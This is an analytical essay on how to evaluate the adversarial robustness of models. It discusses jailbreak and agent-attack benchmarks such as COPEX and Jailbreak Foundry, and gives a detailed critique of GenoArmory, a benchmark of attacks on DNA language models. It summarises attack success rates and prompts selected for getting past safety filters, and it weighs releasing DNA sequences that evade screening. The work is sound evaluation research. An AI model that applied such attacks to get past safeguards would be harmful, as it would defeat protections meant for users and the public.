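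A model's failure on a stored example is evidence that it is vulnerable, provided the example obeys the benchmark's limits, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it is robust. TabPFNv2's results on phishing links made to fool another model showed this.

Each example should come with its original input, the attack and model used to produce it, and the limit on how much the input could be changed. The file format also matters because ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers, so saving an altered image can erase changes smaller than half a level.

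Stored examples become less useful once they enter training data, because a model can learn the right answers to 1,000 published examples without becoming any more robust to new ones. Evaluators can check for this by running the same attack on new inputs. If a model resists 95% of the stored examples but only 40% of comparable new ones made against the same original model, it was probably trained on the stored set or something close to it.

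### Choosing items that defeat certain models

Some benchmark designers admit only items that existing models already fail. Chaturvedi and colleagues propose this for scientific uses of language models. AI agents would write the prompts, and a prompt would enter the benchmark only if its success rate against a chosen set of models and its score for getting past safety filters both reached set thresholds. The proposal is a concept and has no quantitative results yet.

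Such a rule avoids wasting effort on easy prompts, but it puts the models in the suite at a disadvantage. Suppose models A, B, C and D are equally robust, and each fails on a random 20% of 1,000 candidate prompts. The designers admit every prompt that defeats at least two of A, B and C:

| | Models A, B and C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on all 1,000 candidates | 200 each (20%) | 200 (20%) |
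| Failures on the 104 admitted prompts | 72 each (69%) | about 21 (20%) |

D looks far safer only because the designers did not use it to select the prompts. In practice, some prompts are harder for every model, so D would fail on more than 20% and the gap would be smaller.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models and four datasets. They used each model in turn as a filter, removing questions that simple classifiers could answer using the model's internal representations. They then ranked separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions. A model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter came from the same pretrained model.

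Filtering also raised the share of questions with doubtful labels. The stronger the filter model, the less human annotators agreed on the answers to the remaining questions. In a genomics benchmark, the sequences that every model gets wrong may include many whose function the edit actually changed.

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, but this would not remove the doubtful labels. A cleaner solution is to select items using models that will not be ranked, and to report scores on an unfiltered random sample as well. Experts should check the labels of the selected items.

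Models with random outputs also need a fresh run after the successful prompts are selected. If a model gives a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, about 100 prompts will produce harmful answers on one run, but only about 10 of those will do so again on the next.

### Hosted models, errors and repeated runs

A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and then nobody can rerun the test. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which describes common pitfalls in security research on language models, recommends that researchers name the exact version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 instead of GPT-4. They should also state whether they used the API or the website, because the two may have different filters and hidden instructions. Evaluators can check whether the model changed during testing by sending it the same small set of inputs at the start and end.

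Hosted models also return errors. In COPEX, 25 of 3,375 trials (0.7%) ended in a provider error before the model had used any tool. Birhan and colleagues kept these trials in the total and counted them as failed attacks. That makes the models look slightly safer, because a request that got no answer counts as one the model resisted. With S successes and E errors in N trials, the rate without errors would lie between two limits:

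$$\frac{S}{N} \le \text{ASR} \le \frac{S+E}{N}$$

For all nine models together, this range is only 64.4% to 65.1%. But the two most resistant models, Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 45.1%, differ by three successes in 375 trials each. If Opus had four errors that would otherwise have been successes, and Sonnet had none, their order would reverse. If all 25 errors fell on one model, its rate could be 6.7 points too low.

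Birhan and colleagues do not break down the provider errors by model, but a separate count suggests that such problems can be concentrated in a few models. When the second judge reviewed the traces, 25 trials lacked a pair of verdicts because the model had given no response or the judge's own call had failed. Two of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5 Mini, accounted for 19 of these trials.

Evaluators should rerun trials that end in errors and report any remaining errors for each model. They should also separate outages from requests that a provider's safety filter blocked. Blocking a request is a real defence of the hosted service, but it reveals nothing about the model behind the filter.

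Even without errors, one run may not be enough. COPEX set the models' temperature to 0, which should make them choose the most likely word each time, but repeated runs still differed. One experiment added a step in which the model reviews its own actions. In a single run of 30 trials per condition, attack success fell by 6.7 percentage points, or two trials, for both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Over four runs, the average fall was 8.3 points for Sonnet (standard deviation 4.3) and 0.8 points for GPT-5.5 (standard deviation 5.0), so the apparent benefit for GPT-5.5 in the single run was probably due to chance.

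### What supports Auto-ART

Automated tools could make regular retesting much cheaper. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a free one with more than 50 attacks and 28 defences. Before running the attacks, it screens each model with two quick measures. One, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), looks at the model's internal representations and compares the distance between classes with the spread within each class:

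$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

The other, called FOSC, is meant to detect gradient masking. It averages the size of the loss gradient over the test inputs and flags the model if the result is above 0.1.

The evidence comes from ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and 12 set-ups with known gradient masking. RDI ranked the ten models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The full screening procedure detected 11 of the 12 masked set-ups (92%). But Talluri tuned the thresholds on the same leaderboard and chose the FOSC threshold to reach that detection rate on those 12 set-ups. The results are therefore weak evidence about new models, and none of them concern language models or specialised data.

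FOSC also misses the plainest form of masking, gradients of exactly zero. A model that rounds its inputs can have such gradients, and it would score 0 and pass. The tool has two other warning signals, but it needs two of the three to agree. One of the others measures how much the gradient changes under noise, so it would also miss a gradient that is always zero.

Other claims also need care. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness across several types of change as 23.5 points. The results section gives that gap as 11.2 points, and 23.5 as the drop from the usual ℓ∞ score to the worst case. The "346+" automated tests check that the software works, not that its robustness scores are right. The tool's overall security score averages success rates across attacks, as DEEPSEC did.

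Auto-ART may still save time by running many attacks from one program. Researchers should not use its screening scores to decide which attacks to skip on a DNA or forecasting model until someone has validated the scores on such models.

### Keeping a benchmark current

Maintainers can keep old and new scores apart with version numbers. If they add an attack, they should run it on every stored model and publish the updated table as a new version. If they change the test inputs or the limits on the attacker, the old and new scores are no longer comparable. Before each release, they should confirm that a few reference models still get their earlier scores under the old attacks. Fang and colleagues list versioned releases with such tests as future work.

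The maintainers should also rerun submitted models themselves, as RobustBench's maintainers do. Outsiders who find a stronger attack can submit the altered inputs along with their code. Checking that each input stays within the limits and makes the model fail is usually quick, even if finding it took weeks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends a public record of known problems for each benchmark, since reports are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

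Keeping part of the test set private helps detect leaks. Suppose a benchmark draws 500 public and 500 private items at random from the same pool, and a model scores 80% on the public items and 65% on the private ones. The standard error of the gap is about 2.8 points, so a 15-point difference is strong evidence that the model has an unfair advantage on the public items.

When test items are private, outsiders can't check the labels, look for faulty items or develop attacks on them, so they have to trust the maintainers. Testing a hosted model also reveals the private inputs to its provider. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* accepts hidden test sets, access for verified researchers, and release after a fixed delay. Maintainers could publish the private items each year and replace them with new ones, which would let outsiders check old results without exposing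 the current test.

### Release in sensitive domains

Full release helps both defenders and attackers. Talluri argues that withholding a testing tool stops defenders from measuring their exposure but doesn't stop attacks, because the techniques are already in published papers. The results from *Jailbreak Foundry* partly support this. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable original code, yet the success rates of the versions rebuilt from the papers averaged only about 4.5 percentage points below the published rates. The system took an average of 28 minutes to build an attack. Withholding code therefore offers little protection once a paper has described the method in full.

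The argument is weaker for finished attacks and harmful outputs. A list of altered DNA sequences that get past a screening model would save an attacker the search, and some might encode working toxins. A record showing which sequences got past, without the sequences themselves, still lets others recompute the scores. Chaturvedi and colleagues take a similar approach by printing shortened prompts and offering the full versions on request for verification. A reasonable division for a sensitive domain would be:

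| Material | Access |
|---|---|
| Rules, scoring code, judge prompts and pass-or-fail results for each input | Public |
| Attack code for methods already described in public | Public, after notice to affected developers |
| Working harmful inputs and full model responses | Vetted researchers |
| The current private test items | Maintainers only |

Vetting can exclude honest researchers who aren't affiliated with a well-known institution, so the benchmark's maintainers should publish their criteria and let an independent group decide on requests. For most tasks, such as forecasting electricity demand or outlining organs in scans, the altered inputs are much less dangerous and can usually be public.

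Evaluators should tell the affected developers about a serious weakness before publishing it, and set a deadline so that a developer can't delay publication indefinitely. Notice helps most with hosted models, because the developer can protect all users at once. The developer of an open model can release a corrected version but can't change copies already downloaded. Once a developer fixes a hosted model, evaluators can't repeat the original result on the live service, so they should save the responses from before the fix and list the later test as a separate, dated entry in the benchmark.

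## GenoArmory: a genomics benchmark checked part by part

Genomics had several performance benchmarks before it had one for robustness. GUE, introduced with the model DNABERT-2, has 28 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters and telling COVID variants apart. Its extension, GUE+, uses sequences of 5,000 to 10,000 bases. GenBench adds regression tasks, such as predicting how strongly a stretch of fruit-fly DNA boosts a gene's activity. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks*, by Feng, Wu and colleagues, compares five models on tasks ranging from classifying sequences to predicting gene expression.

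GenoArmory (Luo et al., 2025) fine-tunes five models on 26 of GUE's datasets and attacks them with BERT-Attack, TextFooler, PGD and FIMBA. Ten datasets concern epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Six concern promoters, and ten concern the places where transcription factors, proteins that control genes, bind to human or mouse DNA. The sequences are 70 to 1,000 bases long.

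GenoArmory also tests three defences: adversarial training on TextFooler's examples, FreeLB and ADFAR. ADFAR, which comes from language processing, trains a model to detect altered texts as well as classify them, and randomly changes words, using word frequency as a guide. The team published its code, the fine-tuned models and GenoAdv, a dataset of adversarial examples. Before publication, the team sent the models' developers a summary of the weaknesses and offered them early access.

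### Three ways to pick a winner

The attack success rates (ASRs) below are averages over the 26 datasets. The last two columns average over the four attacks:

| Model | Parameters | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | PGD | FIMBA | Mean ASR | Mean rank (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 96.23% | 92.37% | 38.28% | 39.94% | 66.71% | 3.25 |
| Nucleotide Transformer (NT) | 2.5 billion | 99.87% | 96.69% | 38.23% | 37.66% | 68.11% | 2.25 |
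| Nucleotide Transformer 2 (NT2) | 100 million | 99.56% | 96.56% | 34.41% | 36.50% | 66.76% | 4.00 |
| GenomeOcean | 100 million | 99.57% | 99.54% | 36.57% | 41.06% | 69.19% | 2.25 |
| HyenaDNA | 4 million | 99.75% | 88.45% | 47.94% | 30.35% | 66.62% | 3.25 |

HyenaDNA has the lowest mean ASR, NT2 has the best mean rank, and DNABERT-2 has the lowest ASR under the strongest attack. Luo and colleagues call NT2 the most robust because it has the "lowest average rank". This holds in their figure for individual datasets, where rank 1 is the most robust model and NT2 averages 2.73. Their table ranks the models in the opposite order, with 1 as the most vulnerable, so NT2's average of 4.00, the highest of the five, also favours it. A reader who applies the figure's caption to the table would conclude that NT2 is the weakest model.

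The strongest attack is the most relevant of the three measures, because an attacker can choose it. BERT-Attack is the strongest against every model, leaving DNABERT-2 with 3.77% of its correct answers and the others with less than 0.5% of theirs. The paper gives no clean accuracies, but if clean accuracy were 80%, robust accuracy would be at most about 3% for DNABERT-2 and 0.1% for NT. Readers can't safely take clean accuracies from other papers, because Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, found that researchers had evaluated 40 genomic models on separate benchmarks with incompatible protocols.

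All five models therefore fail, and the attack is too strong to show much difference between them. A robustness curve that starts at one changed base would be more useful.

The top three models' mean ASRs are only 0.14 points apart, which is too close to rank them. Results varied by at most 2% across the team's three random seeds, but that variation doesn't include sampling error, and the FIMBA results suggest that the test sets were small. All 26 of FIMBA's scores on HyenaDNA match a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less, such as 31/67 (46.27%) or 37/92 (40.22%), while only about 30% of all two-decimal percentages do. The most likely explanation is that FIMBA ran on about 100 sequences per dataset, of which HyenaDNA had classified perhaps 75 correctly. Averaging three differing runs would rarely give such fractions, so these scores may come from single runs.

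With 75 sequences and an ASR of 30%, the standard error is about 5.3 points per dataset and 1.0 point for the average over 26 datasets. This attack alone therefore adds about 0.26 points of error to HyenaDNA's mean ASR across the four attacks, almost twice the gap between first and third place.

### One attack decides HyenaDNA's place

PGD's success rate on HyenaDNA ranges from 0% to 96.65% across 26 datasets. It is above 90% on 12 of them and at most 25.13% on the other 14. In the figure that ranks the models on each dataset, HyenaDNA comes last on the first group of 12, while on the other 14 it comes first 12 times and second twice.

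Closely related datasets fall on opposite sides of this split. On the five mouse datasets, PGD succeeded 0%, 4.35%, 2.65%, 90.99% and 90.18% of the time. The tasks may differ in some way that affects HyenaDNA, but such a sharp split could also mean that PGD ran properly on only some of the fine-tuned models.

If PGD reached 92% on all 26 datasets, HyenaDNA's mean ASR would rise from 66.62% to about 78%, moving it from the lowest of the five to the highest. To test whether PGD can reach 92%, an evaluator could apply the unlimited-budget check to it on the 14 low-scoring datasets.

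### What the attacks were allowed to change

Luo and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as one that fools the model while staying within a distance ε of the original. They don't give a value for ε or say which distance they used. BERT-Attack's 99% could therefore come from changing two bases in a DNA sequence or half of them.

If the limit was a fixed number of tokens, it favoured HyenaDNA, which reads one base at a time, over NT, which reads six. A limit of 10% of the tokens would be fairer, since it allows about 30 changed bases in a 300-base sequence for either model.

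PGD probably altered the models' embeddings, as Zhan and Moore did in SafeGenes. That would explain why the team describes GenoAdv as a collection of examples from BERT-Attack, TextFooler and FIMBA, with none from PGD. If so, PGD's 39% and BERT-Attack's 99% come from attackers with different capabilities, so their average has no clear meaning.

FIMBA is an even worse fit. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, designed it for gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a sample. After scaling, every gene has a value between −1 and 1. The attack has three steps:

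1. It finds the most similar sample that the model already gets wrong.
2. It uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each gene contributes to a prediction, to choose the genes to alter.
3. It moves the values of those genes towards the values in the misclassified sample.

FIMBA was originally tested on cancer and COVID-19 data with five kinds of classifier, from random forests to a vision transformer, but not with DNA language models. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to sequences. They suggest that its low success rate may come from limits in the released code and the original test set-up, but the mismatch between its numerical inputs and DNA letters is at least as likely a cause.

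The paper describes the altered sequences as indistinguishable from the originals, but reports no test of whether their true labels stayed the same. One of its findings suggests that many labels may have changed. The team counted which parts of DNABERT-2's input sequences BERT-Attack changed most often, and concluded that attacks frequently change biologically important regions. They take this as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. But if an attack destroys the TATA box, a short stretch of DNA that helps some promoters work, the sequence may no longer be a promoter, and the benchmark would count a correct answer as a successful attack.

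Other researchers have tried attacks that follow biological constraints more closely. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues use codon-level changes and back-translation, which converts a protein back into DNA that may use different codons. *Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a genetic search against DNABERT-2 that preserves known functional patterns, keeps the share of G and C bases balanced, and favours more common kinds of mutation. The search found successful attacks with only two or three substitutions in 300 bases. These constraints make it more likely that the changed sequence keeps its true label, but they don't prove that it does.

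### What the defence scores measure

Although the team describes its defence success rate as recovered accuracy, all 15 scores for undefended models equal 100% minus the ASR, give or take rounding. The score is therefore the share of correct answers that a model keeps under attack. Averaged over the five models, the results are:

| Defence | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5.3% | 60.9% |
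| Adversarial training on TextFooler examples | 1.2% | 37.1% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training on GenoAdv | 2.5% | 37.6% | 75.2% |
| FreeLB | 2.0% | 33.3% | 77.0% |
| ADFAR | 7.3% | 49.8% | 69.9% |

No defence protects much against BERT-Attack. Adversarial training helps most against TextFooler, the attack used to generate its training examples. The paper says FreeLB is more effective than adversarial training against TextFooler, but adversarial training scores higher on four of the five models.

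ADFAR has the best scores against both word-replacement attacks, but some of these scores seem to result from faults in the test. With ADFAR, GenomeOcean kept 46.18% of its correct answers under TextFooler. That figure averages 12 datasets on which it kept exactly 100% and 14 on which it kept at most 0.51%. On ten of those 12 datasets, it kept exactly 0% under BERT-Attack.

A model that gives the same answer to every sequence would score 100% under BERT-Attack as well as TextFooler. If both attacks ran on the same defended models, those models were easy to fool, and TextFooler failed to find changes that would fool them. ADFAR's random changes may have disrupted TextFooler's search, or the attack may have crashed.

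The team also doesn't say whether it generated new adversarial examples against each defended model or reused old ones. It probably reran BERT-Attack, which still succeeded almost every time after adversarial training, because stored examples usually become less effective when a model's weights change. The TextFooler results could have come from either method.

### The 34.71% improvement

Luo and colleagues report that adversarial training with GenoAdv improves performance by 34.71% over training with TextFooler examples alone, but elsewhere in the paper they give the same figure as a defence success rate. Neither description matches the mean scores over the 15 combinations of model and attack, which are 37.97% with TextFooler examples and 38.43% with GenoAdv, a gain of less than half a percentage point.

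A figure close to 34.71% does appear if one calculates the relative change for each attack and then averages the three:

| Attack | TextFooler examples | GenoAdv | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 1.23% | 2.48% | +102.1% |
| PGD | 75.57% | 75.16% | −0.5% |
| TextFooler | 37.10% | 37.65% | +1.5% |
| Average of the three changes | | | +34.4% |

If the team used this method, almost all of the improvement comes from BERT-Attack, where the score doubled from a very low base. A defended model that loses 97.5% of its correct answers is hardly safer than an undefended one that loses 98.8%.

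About half of that small rise comes from one model on one dataset. BERT-Attack succeeded only 15% of the time against HyenaDNA trained with GenoAdv on one of the human transcription-factor datasets, but every time on most of the others. If it had succeeded every time on this dataset too, the average improvement would have been about 17% instead of 34%.

GenoAdv also contains BERT-Attack examples, so BERT-Attack is not new to models trained on it. A fairer comparison would train on the same number of examples from each source and test with an attack that neither training set includes. Building a training set from several attacks is still sensible, and GenoAdv did at least slightly better in 12 of the 15 combinations. But most of these gains are under two points, within the variation the team reports between seeds.

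### Claims about tokenisers and types of model

The paper suggests that models with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds tokens of varying length from common runs of bases, are more robust than models with fixed-length tokens. It lists DNABERT-2 and NT2 as BPE models and NT as a fixed-length one. But the Nucleotide Transformer models, including NT2, use fixed tokens of six bases, so BPE can't explain the difference between NT and NT2. NT also has 25 times as many parameters as NT2.

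The remaining model, DNABERT-2, differs from NT in size, training data and architecture as well as tokeniser. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Coding Schemes for Transformer-based Gene Sequence Modeling*, offer a better design for isolating the tokeniser's effect. They compare fixed-length tokens of one, three, four, five and six bases with a BPE vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. An evaluator could take models that differ only in tokeniser and attack each with the same limit on changed bases.

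The abstract also says that classification models are more robust than generative ones. The evidence is one generative model, GenomeOcean. Its mean ASR is about one point above NT's, and the two have the same mean rank. The team fine-tuned all five models as classifiers, so "generative" here describes only how GenomeOcean was pretrained. HyenaDNA was also pretrained generatively, by predicting the next base, and it has the lowest mean ASR of the five. A better test would be to pretrain two models of the same size on the same DNA, one to predict the next token and the other to fill in hidden tokens.

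Size could matter too, since NT is about 600 times as large as HyenaDNA. Attacking models of several sizes from one family would show the effect of size.

### Does quantisation make a model safer?

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Luo and colleagues attacked two models before and after reducing their weights and internal activations to 8 bits. They also tried a version with a modified attention mechanism, which prevents the extreme values that make quantisation less accurate:

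| Model and attack | Original | 8-bit | 8-bit with extreme values removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, TextFooler | 92.37% | 19.90% | 21.34% |
| DNABERT-2, BERT-Attack | 96.23% | 59.46% | 64.71% |
| NT, TextFooler | 98.23% | 66.57% | 68.53% |
| NT, BERT-Attack | 99.87% | 99.37% | 99.42% |

The original figure for NT under TextFooler is 96.69% in the main results, and the scores for individual datasets agree with that lower figure.

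The fall from 92.37% to 19.90% is larger than the improvement from any defence the team tested on DNABERT-2. The team suggests that quantisation creates flat regions, where small changes to the input don't affect the model's output. But flat regions can also hide a model's weaknesses. If rounding removes the small drops in confidence that guide TextFooler, the attack has nothing to guide its choice, even when a damaging change is available.

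The results for individual datasets support this second explanation. Against the 8-bit DNABERT-2, TextFooler succeeded 0% of the time and BERT-Attack 100% on the dataset for the epigenetic mark H3K9ac. The rates were 4.30% and 100% for another mark, H3K79me3, so the 8-bit model was not robust on these two datasets at least.

Lost accuracy might also lower the ASR, because a damaged model may give nearly the same answer for every input. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reported that plain 8-bit quantisation cut DNABERT-2's Matthews correlation coefficient from 59.11 to 33.60, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The score of a version without the extreme values fell only from 59.73 to 57.30. If the same holds in GenoArmory, lost accuracy isn't the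 main reason for the low ASR, because TextFooler also did badly against the version that should have kept its accuracy.

A transfer test would help settle the question. Suppose the original and 8-bit versions of DNABERT-2 both classify the same 1,000 sequences correctly, and TextFooler finds changes that fool the original on about 924 of them. The evaluator then runs those altered sequences through the 8-bit version. If 700 also fool it, the 8-bit model is vulnerable on at least 70% of the 1,000 sequences, and TextFooler's 19.90% success rate against it is low because the search missed changes that work.

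If only 150 adversarial examples transfer to the 8-bit model, quantisation may really help. The evaluator should then try a search that is guided by the original model's confidence and checks each candidate on the 8-bit model. A real attacker could do the same, since the original weights are public. The paper doesn't make clear whether its 8-bit results came from new attacks or stored examples. If they came from stored examples, the 8-bit model still needs to be tested with a new attack.

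### The reruns that would help most

Most of these problems came to light because the team printed the result for every dataset, model and attack. Many benchmarks publish only averages, which would have hidden PGD's split results on HyenaDNA and the run of perfect scores for ADFAR. The published models and stored examples also mean that other researchers can do much of the remaining work without starting again:

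| Question | Rerun | New attacks needed? |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate are the models without an attack? | Run each published model on its original test set | No |
| How large were the changes? | Compare each stored sequence with its original and count the changed bases | No |
| Did the labels survive? | Have biologists check a random sample of altered sequences, and test the doubtful ones in the laboratory | No |
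| Which model is most robust? | Run every attack on the same sequences, with limits of one, two, three, five and ten bases, and count a sequence as broken if any attack succeeds | Yes |
| Does ADFAR work? | Attack each defended model afresh, and average the model's confidence over several runs to cancel out the randomness | Yes |

The first two should come first because they take little effort and could change how readers interpret the other results. If BERT-Attack typically changed half of each sequence, its 99% success rate would be very weak evidence about robustness.

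The state of the code may make the experiments harder to rerun exactly. In April 2026, Luo and colleagues' GitHub page had an open licence and installation instructions but no numbered releases, and the detailed documentation was still marked as coming soon. The example commands load the attack settings from a folder on the team's computing cluster. A numbered release that included those settings would let others confirm which version of the code produced the published tables.

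Such a benchmark is still needed. In March 2026, *Poisoning the Genome* called for robustness tests to become a standard part of evaluating genomic language models and listed standardised adversarial benchmarks as future work. GenoArmory already supplies shared tasks, models and attack code for that purpose. Its maintainers could publish a second version with a stated limit in bases, clean accuracies and results for every sequence.
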